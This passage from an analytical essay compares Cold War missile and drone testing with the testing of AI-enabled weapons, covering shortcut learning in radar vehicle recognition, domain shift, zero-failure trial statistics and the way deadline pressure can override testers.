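Submarines allow a better comparison, because the number in each navy is roughly known. Scharre notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had a much higher accident rate than American ones. Soviet secrecy would tend to hide accidents, so the real gap may be larger. But the Soviet Union also had less money and less experience with quiet, reliable reactors, and Russia kept many of the same boats after 1991 under a different political system. The comparison supports the claim that authoritarian states manage dangerous technology worse,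 but it doesn't show that the type of government is the reason.

### Do autocrats prefer machines to soldiers?

A government that tests weapons badly does less harm if it also distrusts autonomous ones. But Robert Work, the American deputy defence secretary from 2014 to 2017, argued in a December 2015 speech that authoritarian regimes regard people as the weak link and will naturally move towards full automation. His evidence was a Soviet plan to connect sensors and long-range weapons in a completely automated network. The following year he asked how the United States should respond if its rivals built "Terminators" that made faster decisions, even bad ones.

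The same distrust may instead make a ruler who wants to control everything dislike a weapon that acts without orders. He would also have to trust the programmers, the suppliers who tested it and the officers who hold the command codes. The Chinese specialists who doubt that commanders could rely on systems they can't explain have a similar worry, but about military risk rather than the party's grip on power.

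Fear of a coup could make a ruler either more or less willing to adopt armed robots. A robot will not join a mutiny or refuse to fire on a crowd, but one disloyal officer might be able to command hundreds of robots, whereas he would have to persuade hundreds of soldiers.

Remler's account of civilian AI slightly supports Work's side. The Chinese Communist Party tolerates no independent centres of power, yet it is eager to spread AI through the economy and government, which Remler attributes to the party's confidence in its system of control. The party could be less confident about weapons that choose their own targets. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) warn of a different danger, that AI will distort dictators' own decisions. A ruler who already receives false reports could get worse advice from software trained on those reports.

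Military conditions seem to explain more of the decisions to automate weapons than the type of government does. The United States gave Aegis and Patriot highly automated modes because missiles arrive so quickly. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about one minute to decide. Jamming gives Russia a different reason to automate its attack drones, and it gives Ukraine, a democracy, the same reason.

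## What carries over from missiles and remote-controlled robots to AI?

The R-16 and the Uran-9 offer some evidence of how an army might field an AI-enabled weapon too early, but little of how such a weapon would fail. The R-16 failed because of its wiring and launch procedure, and the Uran-9 because of its radio link, sights and mechanics. Neither had a learned model that could misinterpret sensor data.

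The Oko warning system is closer to AI, because its software wrongly classified bright clouds as missile launches in 1983. But its rules were written by hand, so an engineer who knew the cause could look for the faulty rule and change it. A model trained on data stores what it has learned in a very large number of numerical settings, and no single setting corresponds to a rule like "ignore bright clouds". To fix a similar error, developers usually have to retrain the model and retest it.

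### Failures that nobody notices

An AI system's failure can be harder to notice than a missile exploding on its pad. If a drone mistakes a tractor for a howitzer and destroys it, the strike may be recorded as a success. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) cautions that advanced models can produce wrong outputs without warning, and that traditional measures of readiness ignore the quality of the training data.

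A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network on a standard public set of radar images showing ten types of military vehicle, and it identified 99.1% of the test images correctly. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, removing the vehicle and leaving only a thin frame of ground, and retrained the network. It still scored 73.3%, although guessing would give 10%. The training and test images shared background clutter, so the network could learn to recognise the ground instead of the vehicle.

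A second network, which had already learned from about 180,000 radar images, also scored 99.1% on the ordinary test. On images without the vehicles it scored 79.2%, so it was even better at exploiting the background. An army comparing the two networks' ordinary scores would have had no reason to suspect the difference.

Hardware faults can go unnoticed too. No earlier test had revealed the wiring fault in the R-16, and the parachute design that killed Komarov had passed at least four drop tests. But a crash usually forces somebody to investigate, while nobody may ever notice a wrong classification.

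### From the test range to the war

A network that has learned the background of its training images is likely to do badly in other surroundings. Shaya also used a larger set of images showing 40 civilian vehicle types in several scenes. The network trained on sandstone and bare-soil scenes scored 96.8% on new images from those scenes, but only 22.8% on images from factory, urban and woodland scenes. Hiding the background raised the second score to 30.8%, so the unfamiliar surroundings had caused some of the errors, but most of the loss remained without them.

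The quality of real footage also varies, and a model's accuracy can vary with it. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO tested a general image model on 289 pictures of vehicles from three videos shot in Ukraine. It was 81% accurate on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third. The model had no special training for the task, so these scores don't show how a finished weapon would perform. But a tester who had used only the first and third videos would have greatly overestimated the model's accuracy on the second.

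An enemy also tries to make recognition harder. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained software on pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles and found that it did much worse on camouflaged ones. Adding artificial camouflage to the training pictures improved its detection score by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. For the final test, they found only 303 real pictures of camouflaged vehicles, covering seven of the 15 types. A shortage of such pictures makes it hard to train the software and to test it.

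Missile engineers also face changing conditions, as the cold seals on *Challenger* showed, but they can list a missile's parts, how each might fail and the likely effects. Alblas and colleagues say this method needs rethinking for AI because nobody can check every picture a camera might take.

Monitoring the software during a war would help, but an army rarely learns what every target really was. It can instead estimate accuracy from the software's own outputs, but *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) shows that a common family of these methods tends to overestimate a radar detector's performance when conditions change, which is when an army most needs a warning.

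### When the weapon changes after the test

Hardware can change after acceptance. The Plesetsk explosion of 1980 probably followed a change of solder in a type of rocket that had flown for years. Software changes much more often, and Shaya found one way that new training images might make it worse. With no training images from near the radar's viewing angle, the network identified 22.4% of vehicles. When Shaya added images from that angle for most vehicle types, accuracy on the remaining types fell to 9.0%, mostly because the network misidentified them as types that had gained images.

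*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that every new version of a self-driving car's software needs some road testing. But *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) warns that American military acquisition teams could treat a major change to a model as an ordinary software update and skip the checks on its performance.

Some AI systems can change without an update. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and may remember earlier events. It reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, including that a test result stays valid until somebody declares a change to the system.

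In one invented scenario, an AI agent maintains a picture of activity at sea and passes it from one watch officer to the next. Its memory gradually mixes observations with its own earlier guesses. The agent now behaves differently from when it was tested, but nobody orders a new test because the software version hasn't changed.

Testing the parts separately may not be enough either. In another scenario, three agents plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance, and each plan makes sense alone, but the plans assume different timetables. Richard and colleagues reached these conclusions mainly by reasoning from how agents work, not by running trials. Their argument does not cover simpler target-recognition software, which normally keeps no memory between missions.

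### How many trials are enough?

Suppose an army wants to show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. This standard is demanding but familiar, and marks the boundary between the second and third of four levels in the safety scale reproduced in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*.

If the system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through *N* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The testers need enough trials to make such a run unlikely for a system that is not good enough. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, give the formula, in which *c* is the required confidence:

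*N* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For 95% confidence and a failure rate of one in 1,000, *N* is 2,995 trials. Dividing three by the failure rate gives approximately the same number. Higher confidence requires more trials. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), a paper on self-driving cars, gives multipliers from 2.99 to 9.21. The highest is for 99.99% confidence and would require about 9,200 trials at the same failure rate.

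A system that fails on average once in 1,000 uses has only a 5% chance of passing the 2,995-trial test. Even one that fails once in 10,000 uses has only about a 74% chance. The developers therefore need a system much better than the standard, or enough time to fix it and restart the test.

An earlier deadline doesn't reduce the number of trials required, so a shorter programme can support only a weaker claim. If a range can run 20 realistic trials a day, 3,000 trials take 150 days. A 30-day deadline leaves time for only 600.

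| Trials without a failure | Failure rate shown with 95% confidence | Chance that a system failing once in 200 uses would pass |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Below about 1 in 20 | 74% |
| 300 | Below about 1 in 100 | 22% |
| 600 | Below about 1 in 200 | 5% |
| 1,500 | Below about 1 in 500 | 0.05% |
| 2,995 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |

Missile programmes can't run nearly this many trials, and the Sarmat's five known flights leave its reliability almost unknown. A computer can process 3,000 pictures in minutes, so a deadline may reduce the variety of software trials more than their number. Suppose the pictures come from 30 flights, with 100 from each, and the software gets either all the pictures from a flight right or all of them wrong. The army then has only 30 independent trials, and even if all 30 succeed, it can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

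Ivrissimtzis and colleagues, who tested software that estimates people's ages, treat the formula as a rule of thumb because some cases are harder than others. They also warn that setting the decision threshold after seeing the results can make a system look too reliable. A drone developer could do the same by adjusting the confidence score at which the drone attacks until the drone passes its test.

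If a developer retrains the software every month and earlier trials no longer count, the army needs another 3,000 trials each month. Knowledge of the previous version can reduce that number, but only to the extent that the new version resembles it.

### Cheap drones and warning systems

An army can afford to lose many cheap drones, and it can learn from each loss if somebody records the cause. It can also start by claiming only that a new system is safe enough for limited use. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this might work for airliners. Flight tests may provide enough evidence to fly a small fleet for six months, though they can't prove that a new type will be safe for its whole life. Those six months then provide evidence for flying a larger fleet.

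*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* recommends a similar approach for weapons, in which the armed forces approve a few functions first and keep testing the riskier ones. An army with a deadline could, for example, field a drone for use only against armoured vehicles in open country. The Soviet status of "experimental combat duty" could also serve this purpose if the restrictions were enforced. A cheap drone limits what the army loses while it learns from failures, but civilians could still be hurt if the drone attacks their car.

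Reliability is much harder to demonstrate for a warning system. If its software judged once a minute whether an attack was under way, and was wrong once in 1,000 times, it would raise about 526 false alarms a year. To show with 95% confidence that it raised fewer than one every ten years, testers would have to watch it for about 30 years without a single false alarm, and the satellites and software would change several times in that period.

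*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that AI might reduce both false alarms and missed attacks by processing more data. That is plausible, but testers can't count missed nuclear attacks because there have been no attacks to detect. They have to rely on simulations and other countries' test launches.

The CNAS summary of recommended practices says testers should identify catastrophic errors in advance, especially in strategic command systems, and plan how to prevent or detect them. If a person checks each alarm, as Petrov did, the software doesn't need to be as reliable, but only if that person has some time and a source of information other than the software.

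### Who can refuse to meet the date?

Missile testers and AI testers face much the same problem of authority. An AI tester who finds a dangerous fault needs the power to stop the trial or withhold approval, and a superior who, unlike Marshal Nedelin, will accept that decision. Richard and colleagues point out that somebody outside the test organisation usually decides whether to field a weapon, and also considers cost, military need and the schedule. This is reasonable, because measuring a risk in a test doesn't determine whether it is worth taking.

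Whoever approves a weapon needs to hear about its faults. Anisimov's list of the Uran-9's failures was useful because it was specific. For a learned model, the equivalent would include the scenes in which it failed and its score on scenes with the vehicles removed. A commander who hears only that the software is 99% accurate may approve a weapon that has learned to recognise fields instead of the vehicles in them.

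A deadline can override both safeguards, and not only in authoritarian states. The US Department of War (2026), the renamed defence department, called in a memorandum of 9 January 2026 for the latest AI models to be available to its forces within 30 days of public release. The memorandum listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, and gave a board that meets monthly the power to waive requirements not set by law. Hegseth, the defence secretary, said such barriers were "now treated as operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

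The memorandum does not make every American AI project a rushed programme. It covers office software as well as military systems, leaves legal requirements in place and does not specify any test to drop. It also had a military rationale, the belief that moving too slowly was riskier than fielding imperfect AI. But the 30 days run from a company's release date, regardless of how long a military trial takes. FAS's *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* adds that the department lacks standard safety benchmarks for AI, and that experts have not agreed how often to repeat the tests.

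Nedelin could not reject the proposal to drain the R-16 without other people hearing, and some of them remembered it. An official with a deadline for an AI system could test it on easier pictures, accept a higher failure rate or count 100 frames from one flight as 100 trials, and few people would notice. This is harder if the testers write down the conditions, the number of trials and the acceptable failure rate before they see any results.
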